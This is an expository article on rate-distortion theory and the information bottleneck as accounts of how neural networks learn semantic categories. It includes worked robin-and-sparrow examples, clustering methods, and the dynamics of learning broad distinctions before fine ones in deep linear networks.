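# Rate-distortion and information bottleneck accounts of how neural networks learn semantic structure

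## What compression and semantic structure mean here

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, where a description saves space by giving up some accuracy. It describes the fewest bits a description can use for a given amount of acceptable error. Researchers have applied it, along with a later, related theory called the information bottleneck, to explain why trained neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, tend to group things by meaning. Their internal codes for "robin" and "sparrow" usually resemble each other more than either resembles the code for "sofa", even though no one programmed in a rule about birds.

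On the compression account, semantic structure arises because a network cannot keep everything about its inputs. It has to merge some of them, and it merges those it can treat alike with little added error. The merged groups resemble categories such as "bird" or "furniture". Inputs within a category still differ, as a robin does from a sparrow or fear does from nervousness. A network that has learned the broad category may have erased such a difference, made it less prominent, or kept it only where the task needs it. Distinguishing these cases requires some definitions.

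### Bits, encoders and representations

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gave engineers a way to measure information without considering what a message means. Shannon wrote that the semantic side of communication was "irrelevant to the engineering problem". For that problem, all that matters is that the sender chose the message from a set of possible ones.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which message will come, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the message is equally likely to be any of eight words (robin, sparrow, ostrich, emu, footstool, desk lamp, sofa and wardrobe), the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the word.

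An encoder is a rule that turns an input X into an internal code Z, called the representation. For example, an encoder that outputs 0 for the four birds and 1 for the four pieces of furniture represents each word with one digit. In a neural network, the encoder is everything up to and including a chosen layer, and the representation is the vector of activations, or list of numbers, that layer outputs. Because the rule may involve chance, we write an encoder in general form as a set of probabilities p(z|x).

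Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the average number of bits by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. It equals H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. With the bird-or-furniture encoder, 2 of the 3 bits remain, so I(X;Z) is 1 bit. As Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) explain in *The information bottleneck method*, the average code covers 2^H(X|Z) inputs, which is four words in this example.

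The rate of the representation, I(X;Z), has little to do with its physical size. An encoder that repeats its single binary digit a thousand times still has a rate of 1 bit, and a layer with thousands of activations could have a low rate if those activations depended on very little about the input.

### Lossy compression, and who decides what to lose

A zip file is lossless, meaning the original can be recovered exactly. A JPEG is lossy because it discards subtle shifts of colour that the eye barely registers. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay for a general audience, the Princeton researcher Henry Conklin gives the example of a phone photo that would take about 25 megabytes as raw colour values but takes about 3 as a JPEG.

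Some loss is often unavoidable. Shannon noted that an exact description of a continuous quantity, such as a sound wave, needs infinitely many binary digits, so any real channel can transmit it only to within a tolerance. He showed that any reasonable measure of fidelity can be written as an average of a kind of distance between the input and the output. Later writers call this distance the distortion, d(x,z), which measures how poorly z represents x.

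The rate-distortion function then gives the lowest possible price for a chosen tolerance:

R(D) = the smallest I(X;Z) over all encoders p(z|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

Reporting the tosses of a fair coin without error takes 1 bit per toss. If 11 per cent of the reports may be wrong, half a bit per toss is enough. Here the distortion is the share of wrong reports, and the same curve also gives the least distortion possible at a fixed number of bits. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) use this second form in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* and suggest that it may fit the brain, where metabolic and physical limits fix the number of bits available.

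The best encoder minimises the rate plus β times the distortion, where β sets how much errors matter. Tishby and colleagues give the solution as p(z|x) ∝ p(z)·exp(−β d(x,z)), so the probability of assigning an input to a code falls exponentially as the distortion d(x,z) rises. At β = 0, all inputs are grouped together. As β grows, the group splits, first along the differences that cause the most distortion when ignored, then along those that cause less. In the theory, a fine distinction such as that between robins and sparrows therefore appears once β is high enough for the reduction in distortion to outweigh the added rate.

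The groups that compression produces depend on the choice of d. Suppose d is 1 for confusing a bird with a piece of furniture and 0 for any other mistake. One bit then achieves zero distortion by separating birds from furniture. If d is instead 1 only for confusing a light item with a heavy one, one bit again achieves zero distortion, but the light group is robin, sparrow, footstool and desk lamp, and the heavy group is ostrich, emu, sofa and wardrobe. The compression is just as severe, but neither group resembles a semantic category. If d is 1 for every mistaken identity, zero distortion takes all 3 bits and no two items share a group.

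Tishby and colleagues thought the main weakness of rate-distortion theory was that choosing the distortion measure also determines which features survive compression. In their example, a transcript of speech needs far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps every word, but it is useless for recognising the speaker. Machine learning usually measures distortion by how badly a system rebuilds its input. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes this convention for autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. But reconstruction error is a poor guide to meaning. A bird's beak may fill very few pixels, so blurring it adds little error even when the beak matters for identifying the bird. Tishby and colleagues proposed instead to choose a second variable worth predicting and measure distortion by how much information about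 that variable is lost. This is the idea of the information bottleneck.

### Clusters, levels and good examples

The standard description of semantic structure comes from psychology. Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) describes category systems along two dimensions. The vertical dimension is inclusiveness, as in the series robin, bird, animal. The horizontal dimension separates categories at the same level, such as dog, car and chair, and it also covers how some members of a category are better examples than others.

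Some levels are more useful than others. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of thing from nine hierarchies. Broad names like "furniture" drew very few common attributes. Names at the middle level, such as "chair", drew significantly more, and narrower names like "kitchen chair" brought no significant further gain. They called the middle level basic. For living things, they had expected "sparrow" and "maple" to be basic, but the attribute lists put the basic level one step up, at "bird" and "tree". The distinction between a robin and a sparrow is therefore finer than the ones people ordinarily use, but people still retain it. When adults were shown pictures of such things, they nearly always gave the basic-level name, although they also knew the narrower one.

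Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. For instance, people consider a robin a very good example of a bird and a penguin a rather poor one. Rosch and Mervis (1975) noted that people rate typicality reliably and that the ratings predict performance on other tasks. For example, people are quicker to agree that an item belongs to a category when it is typical. Typical members also share more attributes with other members of their category and fewer with members of contrasting categories.

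*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) uses the theory of conceptual spaces to interpret the same ideas spatially for vectors. In this interpretation, a concept is a region, its typical members lie near the centre, and distance represents dissimilarity. Any compression account must also accommodate typicality. An encoder that gives all birds the same code clusters them perfectly, but that code cannot be used to rank robin above penguin, so graded categories need more bits than sharp ones.

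Rosch's explanation of categories already resembled an argument about compression. She held that a category system should give the most information for the least cognitive effort, and that an organism gains nothing by telling two stimuli apart when the difference is irrelevant to its purposes. But she had no unit for measuring either the information or the effort.

### The thesis in three steps

With those units the compression thesis runs as follows.

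1. A limited rate forces a system to merge inputs.
2. The cheapest merges join things that predict the same consequences.
3. The resulting groups therefore line up with meaning.

If I(X;Z) is smaller than H(X), the code must leave some inputs confusable, but whether trained networks have a limited rate at all needs evidence. Naming one word out of 50,000 takes less than 16 bits, while a layer of 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, so there is no obvious shortage of capacity in the activations. Conklin instead places the limit in the weights, since a language model compresses tens of terabytes of text into gigabytes and cannot store all of it verbatim. This limits what a model remembers of its training text, but it doesn't imply that a layer keeps little about the sentence it is processing. Plisiecki cites recent work in which the internal states of language models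 preserve far more of the input than people had assumed. Any pressure on the rate probably has to come from the way training works or from noise, and researchers still need to measure it.

The claim about which merges lose little is true by construction if the loss is defined as the predictive information a merge destroys. If the thing to predict is whether an animal flies, merging robin with sparrow destroys no information, while merging robin with emu destroys one bit whenever the animal is one of those two, if they are equally common. In one of Conklin's examples, vervet monkeys use three alarm categories, eagle, snake and leopard, which is about as many as there are kinds of danger to act on. But if the thing to predict is song, merging robin with sparrow also destroys substantial information. Applying the theory to a network therefore requires knowing what the network has to predict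 and how heavily its training penalises a lost distinction. For language models, Conklin's answer to what is predicted is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The theory also describes the best possible code without guaranteeing that training will find it. JPEG and MP3, the usual illustrations, shed little light on whether training will do so, because they were designed by engineers who knew about human sight and hearing.

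The claim that the groups match human meaning is empirical. It first requires that attributes come in bundles, which is Rosch's second principle. Wings, for example, go with feathers more often than with fur. If attributes combined at random, "bird" would save hardly any more bits than an arbitrary group of animals. Rosch also reported that "sparrow" can replace "bird" in a sentence about twenty or so birds twittering on a telephone wire, while "turkey" makes the sentence ludicrous, and that typicality ratings predict how well such swaps work. This is consistent with the thesis, because good members of a category fit the same contexts in text, and a language model learns to predict those contexts.

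Two cautions apply even where the match is good. Rosch was explaining the categories found in a culture's language, and she came to suspect that some attributes depend on the categories they were supposed to explain. For example, a piano is "large" only for a piece of furniture. The vocabulary of a model's training text already contains those categories, so the model's agreement with them is weaker evidence than it looks. Grouping by meaning also does not by itself show that compression was the cause. A network could discard nothing and still place similar things together because they call for similar outputs.

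### Three things people call compression

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the different uses of the word "compression". One common use refers to encoding text in a shorter form without losing any information. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly half redundant, so it can be shortened without losing a letter. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it very effectively, by assigning short codes to likely words. The original text must be recoverable exactly, so the code has to keep words like "robin" and "sparrow" distinct. This kind of compression is a separate subject from the merging of inputs inside a network.

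In the thesis, compression means a lower rate, or fewer bits about the input. Geometric compression, in which the vectors for similar inputs move closer together, is different, but writers easily conflate the two. Conklin does so when he argues that a lossy format brings functionally similar things close together by discarding detail. Mutual information does not depend on distance. If each of the eight words has its own vector, multiplying every vector by 0.1 shrinks all the distances to a tenth but leaves the rate at 3 bits. If the birds share one code and the furniture another, the rate is 1 bit regardless of the distance between the codes. Distance affects the rate only when noise or rounding blurs the vectors, because close neighbours are then the first to become confusable.

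The difference between giving two inputs similar vectors and giving them the same code is crucial for fine distinctions. The vectors for robin and sparrow may sit almost on top of each other inside a tight cluster of birds. If they still differ consistently, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen vectors, may separate them easily, but no classifier can separate them if the encoder has given both birds the same code.

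## Grouping words by their contexts and the information bottleneck method (1993 to 2005)

The idea of measuring distortion by lost predictions grew out of a practical problem in language processing. A program that chooses between two readings of a sentence needs information about which nouns go with which verbs, but most sensible pairs are too rare to count reliably, even in a very large collection of text. In *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993) therefore grouped nouns that occur with similar verbs, so that evidence about one noun could help predict which verbs another would occur with.

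### Nouns described by their verbs

They described each noun n only by the verbs that take it as a direct object, using p(v|n), the share of the noun's occurrences with each verb v. The program had no definitions or lists of attributes, so any semantic order in the results had to come from the verb counts. Each cluster also has a distribution over verbs, called its centroid, which is a weighted average of its nouns' distributions. Membership is soft, so a noun can belong to several clusters with different probabilities.

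To compare a noun with a centroid, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v)/q(v)].

This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data that follow p with a code designed for q. It is zero when p and q are identical and infinite when something possible under p has zero probability under q. Infinite values would spoil direct comparisons between nouns, because most nouns never occur with most verbs. A centroid avoids this problem because it gives some probability to every verb its members occur with. Pereira and colleagues had to choose this divergence. They called it a "natural choice" and noted, among other things, that it measures the information lost when a centroid stands in for a noun.

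Their first test used the 64 nouns that appeared most often as objects of "fire" in a year of Associated Press newswire, described by 2,147 verbs. The first split put weapons and projectiles in one group and people who are fired from jobs in the other. The next split divided the weapons group into projectiles and guns, though less sharply, possibly because the newswire had too few contexts that distinguished them. A fuller account of the experiment, *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, adds that "rocket" lay close to the centroids of both the projectile and gun groups and had a high probability of belonging to each.

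In a larger test of how many distinctions were worth keeping, Pereira and colleagues clustered the 1,000 most frequent nouns in 44 million words of newswire, using 756,721 verb–noun pairs and holding back another 81,240. More clusters always improved the fit to the pairs used for clustering, but the fit to the held-back pairs improved only up to 206 clusters, or about five nouns per cluster, and then got worse. Some of the finer differences in the counts were evidently accidents of sampling. When data is limited, ignoring small differences can therefore improve prediction, which is a separate reason to merge words from a shortage of bits.

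The clusters also gave more than one bit of information about which verbs take another 1,000 nouns that were not used in the clustering. Pereira and colleagues thought many clusters looked semantically significant, but they wanted a stricter test and suggested comparing the clusters with human judgements.

### A second variable in place of a distortion measure

In 1999 Tishby and colleagues turned this procedure into a general method. The input X can be anything, and the relevance variable Y is whatever the code should help to predict. In the newswire experiments, X was the noun and Y was the verb. The encoder computes the code Z from X alone, so Z can never carry more information about Y than X does. The information bottleneck (IB) problem is to find the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

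I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term, I(X;Z), is the rate, and the second rewards information about Y. A further bit about the input is worth keeping only if it brings at least 1/β bits about Y. As β rises from 0, the best code moves along a curve in the information plane, the plot of I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z), and the slope of the curve at each point is 1/β. This curve is the IB bound, and researchers later compared real vocabularies, such as colour names, with it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) note in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that Witsenhausen and Wyner had already posed a slightly different form of the optimisation problem in 1975, for a purpose unrelated to learning.

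At very large β, the best code keeps all the information X carries about Y and as little else as possible. Statisticians call such a summary a minimal sufficient statistic. It gives two inputs the same code if and only if they lead to exactly the same predictions about Y, since separating such inputs would raise the rate without adding information about Y. At smaller values of β, the code can lose some relevant information in return for a lower rate.

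An optimal encoder must satisfy three equations together:

1. p(z|x) ∝ p(z) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])
2. p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)
3. p(z) = Σₓ p(z|x) p(x)

The first equation assigns each input mostly to the codes whose predictions resemble its own. (D in the exponential must be in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) The factor p(z) gives more weight to codes already in frequent use, unlike the 1993 membership formula. The second equation sets each code's prediction to the average of its members' predictions, as with the earlier centroids. The third equation calculates how often each code occurs.

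The first equation has the same form as the rate-distortion solution, with the KL divergence where the distortion d used to be. Nobody has to put it there. The relevant information that a code loses is

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = the average of D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] over inputs and their codes.

Since I(X;Y) depends only on the data, maximising the relevant information kept is the same as minimising the average divergence. The IB objective is therefore rate plus β times distortion, up to a constant, and the distortion measure comes from the joint statistics of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues wrote that the divergence "emerged" from the optimisation. Unlike an ordinary distortion measure, it is not fixed in advance. When a word joins a code, the code's average prediction shifts, which changes the distortion from assigning every other word to that code.

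The groups still depend on the choice of relevance variable and the decision to measure loss in Shannon's bits. Clustering nouns by their adjectives instead of their verbs, for example, could produce different groups. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) attributes the decision to use bits to intuition and says that a connection with coding under logarithmic loss came later. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the one that occurs. The KL divergence is then the extra loss from predicting with the group's average instead of the word's own distribution. A task with different penalties, such as one where a single kind of mistake is disastrous, could justify different merges.

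### Solving the equations

Each equation depends on the others, so Tishby and colleagues solved them by iteration. The algorithm starts from a guess, computes the encoder from equation 1, updates the other two distributions, and repeats. No step increases the sum of the rate and β times the average divergence, and this sum cannot be negative, so the procedure converges.

The algorithm may still converge to the wrong answer. The sum is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all three together, and Tishby and colleagues warned that their proof did not establish a unique solution. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, emphasises that satisfying the equations is necessary but not sufficient for a code to be optimal. The simplest example is a code that ignores its input. All its values lead to the same prediction, so under equation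 1 their probabilities do not depend on the input, and the code satisfies all three equations at every β.

### Four words and four contexts

A small example shows what the equations do to broad and fine distinctions. Suppose that four words are equally likely and occur in four contexts with these probabilities:

| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
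| sparrow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| salmon | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The bird words and fish words never share a context. "Robin" and "sparrow" occur in the same two contexts and differ only in how often they occur in each, as do "trout" and "salmon".

Each context has an overall probability of one quarter, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Once the word is known, its context is a 60–40 choice, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The words therefore carry I(X;Y) = 2 − 0.971 = 1.029 bits of information about context.

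A hard code assigns every word to a single group. One such code has a group for birds and a group for fish. It uses 1 bit per word, and because two contexts are equally likely within each group, 1 bit of uncertainty about the context remains. The code therefore keeps 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about context. A second hard code gives each word its own group. It uses 2 bits per word and keeps all 1.029 bits, so the first code loses 0.029 bits by comparison. The divergence gives the same loss, since replacing robin's distribution (0.6, 0.4) with the bird average (0.5, 0.5) loses 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8 = 0.029 bits, and the result is the same for the other three words.

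Telling robin from sparrow and trout from salmon takes one more bit and adds 0.029 bits of relevant information. The four-group code beats the two-group code only if 0.029β is greater than 1, so β must be above about 34.4.

The equations allow something in between, because a word can be assigned to codes with probabilities. Suppose the birds have two codes, A and B, that start out nearly identical. Robin is assigned to A with probability 0.51 and to B with probability 0.49, and sparrow the reverse. Equation 2 then gives (0.502, 0.498) as A's prediction for the two bird contexts and (0.498, 0.502) as B's. Putting these predictions into equation 1 changes robin's probability of being assigned to A to 0.508 at β = 20, or to 0.512 at β = 30.

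Each round multiplies a small lean towards one code by 0.04β. Below β = 25 this factor is less than one, so the lean shrinks to zero and A and B become the same code. Above 25 the lean grows, and the birds begin to separate. At β = 30 the lean stops growing when robin goes to A about five times in six. The fish behave in the same way. The full solutions are as follows.

| β | Chance that robin gets code A | Bits about the word, I(X;Z) | Bits about context, I(Z;Y) |
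|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% (A and B identical) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 50% (A and B identical) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 83% | 1.35 | 1.013 |
| 40 | 95% | 1.70 | 1.023 |
| 50 | 98% | 1.86 | 1.027 |
| no limit | 100% | 2.00 | 1.029 |

At β = 30, the IB objective (lower is better) is −29.00 for the two-group code, −28.87 for the four-group code and −29.04 for the soft code. The soft code does best because the first fraction of a bit used to distinguish robin from sparrow adds the most information about context, 0.04 bits per bit of rate. Later fractions add less, and the average over the whole bit is 0.029. The two thresholds, 25 and 34.4, are the reciprocals of 0.04 and 0.029.

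The broad distinction has a much lower threshold. Each bit about whether the word is a bird or a fish gives a full bit about context, so the two groups separate as soon as β passes 1. The separation is immediate and complete, as is characteristic when the input determines the label with certainty. Any other bits in a code identify which bird or which fish, and each gives at most 0.04 bits about context. Between β = 1 and β = 25, the best code therefore uses one bit for the broad distinction and none for the fine ones.

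Within that range, the best code does not distinguish robin from sparrow at all. When β is above 25, it distinguishes them, but only partly and unreliably. At β = 30, for example, a system that receives code A and guesses "robin" rather than "sparrow" is right about 83 per cent of the time.

### Critical values of β

Pereira and colleagues used the same behaviour of near-identical copies to grow their clusters. They began with a single cluster at a very low β and gave it a twin with a slightly altered centroid. While β was below the cluster's critical value, re-estimation drew the twins back together. Once β passed that value, the twins moved apart and became two new clusters. Raising β further and repeating the process for each new cluster produced a tree of ever finer groups.

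The method is called deterministic annealing by analogy with slow cooling in physics, with 1/β acting as the temperature. At a high temperature everything is in one group, and as the temperature falls, the group splits into smaller ones in a series of phase transitions. Tishby and colleagues found the same hierarchy of splits in the general method.

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) shows that a group becomes unstable at β = 1/σ₂², so the critical values can be calculated instead of found by trial and error. Here σ₂ measures the strongest correlation between inputs and outcomes that remains inside the group. For discrete variables, it is the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries p(x,y|z)/√(p(x|z)p(y|z)). For the bird group, this matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and singular values 1 and 0.2, so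 the critical β is 1/0.2² = 25. For all four words together, σ₂ is 1, so birds separate from fish at β = 1.

The threshold therefore rises steeply as the correlation between a distinction and its consequences weakens. If robin and sparrow had a 70–30 preference instead of 60–40, σ₂ would be 0.4 and the birds would begin to separate at β = 6.25. With a 51–49 preference, they would stay together until β reached 2,500.

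*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) studies the first threshold, below which the best code learns nothing. This threshold depends on the largest subset of examples that is typical and whose labels are confident and unevenly distributed. A code is therefore unlikely to learn a small or ambiguous group of inputs first.

Similar thresholds exist for continuous variables. In 2005 Gal Chechik and colleagues solved the problem for inputs and outcomes that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. As Wu and Fischer recount, the critical values of β are exactly 1/(1 − λ), where each λ comes from comparing the input's variation before and after the outcome is known. Each λ equals 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation with the outcome along one direction of the input, so the threshold is again 1/ρ². As β rises, the code adds one direction after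 another, starting with the one that best predicts the outcome. The code is a list of numbers, like a network's activations, and contains nothing about the directions not yet added.

Wu and Fischer also tested the thresholds on neural networks whose training objective included an approximate bottleneck term. They took four classes of handwritten digits, corrupted some of the labels, and trained a separate network at each of many values of β. As β increased, the networks learned the classes one at a time, from the most reliably labeled to the least. The class with the noisiest labels appeared at a lower β than the theory predicted, which Wu and Fischer thought might be because the training objective was only approximate. The experiment supports the predicted order, but only for networks trained with an objective that explicitly penalized the information they kept.

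Near a critical value the iterative algorithm becomes very slow, a problem that Agmon calls critical slowing down. In the bird example at β = 24, each round multiplies the lean by 0.96, so it takes about 17 rounds to halve. At β = 12.5 it halves in one round. Stopping too early near a threshold can leave traces of a distinction that the optimal code would discard, or miss one that it would keep. A bad starting point can also keep the algorithm from finding the best code. If A and B begin as exact copies at β = 30, they stay exact copies in every round, and the resulting two-group code still satisfies the equations but is no longer the best.

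### When robin and sparrow stop sharing contexts

Merging robin and sparrow has so far lost little information about context only because the two words have nearly the same context distribution. Suppose instead that each of the four words has two contexts of its own, eight in all, and occurs in them in the same 60–40 proportions. The context now identifies the word, so I(X;Y) is 2 bits. The two-group code still keeps 1 bit, while the four-group code keeps 2. The extra bit of rate now adds a full bit of information about context, up from 0.029, and the threshold for separating robin from sparrow falls from 25 to 1.

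In this version, the method no longer favours grouping the birds together. Merging robin with sparrow loses as much information as merging robin with trout, and all four words separate at the same β. Other similarities between the birds, such as having wings, matter only if they affect the words' contexts.

For a broad category to contain a useful finer distinction, the contexts of its words must partly overlap. Suppose that each of the two bird words appears half the time in a context they share and half the time in a context of its own, and that the two fish words do likewise. Each bit used to tell the birds apart then gives half a bit of information about context. The best code has two groups for β between 1 and 2, and four groups above 2. The threshold for separating the same two words could therefore be quite different in birdwatchers' notes and in newswire, because their contexts may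 overlap by different amounts.

### Merging from the bottom up

Annealing starts with one group and divides it. Slonim and Tishby (1999), in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, worked in the opposite direction. Their algorithm gives every input its own group and then repeatedly merges the pair whose merger loses the least information about Y. For groups i and j the loss is

(p(i) + p(j)) · JS[p(y|i), p(y|j)],

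where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their weighted mean. Two groups are cheap to merge if they are rare or if they make similar predictions. A rare word can therefore disappear into a group that it fits badly, because the mistake seldom matters.

In the original four-word example, merging robin with sparrow loses 0.5 × 0.029 = 0.0145 bits, and so does merging trout with salmon. Merging robin with trout would lose half a bit. The algorithm therefore merges the two similar pairs first. It then joins birds to fish, which loses 1 bit, nearly 70 times as much as either earlier merger. Slonim and Tishby suggested that a jump like this indicates a meaningful number of groups.

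Slonim and Tishby tried the algorithm on 20,000 messages from 20 internet discussion groups. X was a word and Y was the discussion group in which it appeared. For two groups on similar topics, atheism and religion, they reduced 5,765 words to 50 clusters and lost only about 0.1 per cent of the information about the group. Six clusters still kept about 90 per cent. When Y covered all 20 groups, 5,148 words in 50 clusters kept only about 70 per cent, and even 515 clusters kept just 86 per cent. The vocabularies were of similar size, but distinguishing 20 groups depended on many more distinctions between words than distinguishing two. These percentages come from the same counts used to build the clusters, so they do not measure how well the clusters would predict the source of new messages, which Pereira and colleagues had tested with held-back data.

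The algorithm needs no random starting point, and one pass produces a grouping of every size. But it takes a lot of computation for large vocabularies, and it never reverses a merger, so choosing the best merger at each step may not produce the best final grouping. Hard groups also fall short of the IB bound, as the four-word example showed at β = 30. For a fixed number of groups, however, Slonim and Tishby's hard groups kept more information about Y than soft ones. Slonim and Tishby recommended starting with the hard groups and then lowering β in the equations to soften them, which avoids having to locate the splits. Which method is better depends on whether the number of codes or the number of bits is more limited.

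### From an optimal code to a trained network

Given the joint probabilities of X and Y and a value of β, an optimal code provably groups inputs by how similar their conditional distributions over Y are. It merges two inputs completely when distinguishing them would add too little information about Y at that β. When X is a word and Y is its context, the groups will tend to follow meaning if words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts.

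A network trained in the ordinary way may not be a code of this kind, because its training objective rewards accurate prediction and includes no explicit penalty on the rate. Wu and Fischer point out that as β grows without limit, the IB objective reduces to maximum likelihood, the usual training loss for a classifier, which places no constraint on the flow of information. In the four-word example, that limit gives every word its own code. An ordinarily trained network would merge robin with sparrow only if something outside the stated objective, such as noise or a shortage of data, penalised the extra bit.

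The method also assumes that p(x,y) is known, whereas a network learns from a sample. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2022) bounds the error in estimating the relevant quantities from m examples. The bound is proportional to |Z| log m/√m, where |Z| is the number of possible codes, so doubling the number of codes takes roughly four times as many examples to keep the same guarantee. Fine distinctions are therefore harder to estimate as well as less useful, and a network that misses one may have seen too little data. Even with unlimited examples, the optimal code would be hard to find. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that the problem seems impossible to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically, so researchers usually cannot compute the optimal code to compare it with a large network.

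Mutual information does not depend on the distance between activations, so the information bottleneck equations alone cannot explain why a network gives robin and sparrow similar activations. Alomrani reports that two networks can be equivalent as measured by mutual information while one has a clearly better decision rule and more resistance to noise.

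## Networks that learn broad categories before narrow ones (2004 to 2019)

A rival explanation of why trained networks give robin and sparrow similar activations relies on gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, and needs no penalty on the rate. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error. Broad distinctions, such as animal against plant, usually account for more of that error than narrow ones, such as robin against sparrow, so the network learns the broad ones first. For part of its training, it therefore treats robins and sparrows nearly alike.

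### Eight plants and animals

*Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) summarises their 2004 book, which developed this explanation through computer simulations. The main example is a small network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. It has an input unit for each of eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations, such as "can" and "has". For the inputs "canary" and "can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The item inputs feed into a layer of eight units that represents the item. Training reduces the squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers, and does not reward a shorter code.

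The weights start small and random, so all eight representations are nearly the same at first. Plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species from each other. The representations change in waves, with less change in between. The network's answers improve in the same order, so it learns that a canary can grow before it learns that a canary can sing. Partway through training, it also wrongly outputs that the pine has leaves, because most plants do, and later corrects the mistake.

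Rogers and McClelland attribute this order to coherent covariation, the tendency of some properties to occur together across many items. All the animals have skin and can move, so training on any animal pushes the weights in much the same direction. Only the canary sings, so only training on the canary pushes the weights toward learning that property.

In the trained network, the representations of robin and canary differ but are closer together than those of robin and oak. When Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the representations, the network lost specific properties first and general ones last. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, show a similar pattern. One patient who copied a camel from memory left out the hump, and another drew a swan with four legs. The network can therefore learn a fine distinction and still lose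 it first when noise limits how precisely it can use its representations.

The training data already contained the hierarchy, because researchers had written the lists of properties by hand from a taxonomy. *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* partly addresses this limitation by revisiting the model with raw pixels and newer network techniques.

### Splitting the data into modes

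Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, replaced the simulation with a network whose learning they could solve exactly. The network is linear, so each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A first weight matrix W₁ turns an input x, which identifies an item, into a hidden representation h, and a second matrix W₂ turns h into predicted properties. A single matrix, W₂W₁, could make the same predictions, but using two layers changes how the network learns.

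If the inputs are uncorrelated and learning is slow, the training data affect learning only through the input-output correlation matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the examples, where y is the list of correct properties. Each entry of C measures how strongly one item goes with one property. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

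Each term is a mode. The vector v places the items along one dimension, u gives the properties that go with that dimension, and the singular value s measures how strongly they are associated.

One of Saxe and colleagues' simulations has four items and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own. If an entry of 1 means that an item has a property and 0 that it does not, the decomposition gives these modes:

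| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animal against plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree against flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The squared singular values are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, the number of item–property pairs in the data. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the bird–fish mode because it involves all four items and captures the properties shared within each kingdom.

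### How fast each mode grows

Let a be the strength that a mode has reached in the network's predictions. It starts near zero and ends at s. In a network with two layers of weights, a is the product of the mode's strength in the first layer and its strength in the second. The correction to each layer is proportional to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the strength in the other layer. If the two layers start out balanced, this gives

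τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. When a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This is an S-shaped curve. The time it takes to rise from a small value ε to within ε of s is approximately

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

Suppose a broad distinction has s = 4, a fine one has s = 1, and ε = 0.01. The broad distinction takes (τ/4) ln 400, or about 1.5τ, and the fine one takes τ ln 100, or about 4.6τ.

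In a shallow network, by contrast, there is only one layer of weights and the correction to it depends only on the remaining error, so τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength of the mode. Every mode then covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time. The table shows how much of each distinction the two networks have learned if both start from 0.01.

| Time | Deep network, broad distinction | Deep network, fine distinction | Shallow network, either distinction |
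|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% | 53% |
| 1.5τ | nearly 100% | 17% | 78% |
| 2.3τ | nearly 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 4.6τ | nearly 100% | 99% | 99% |

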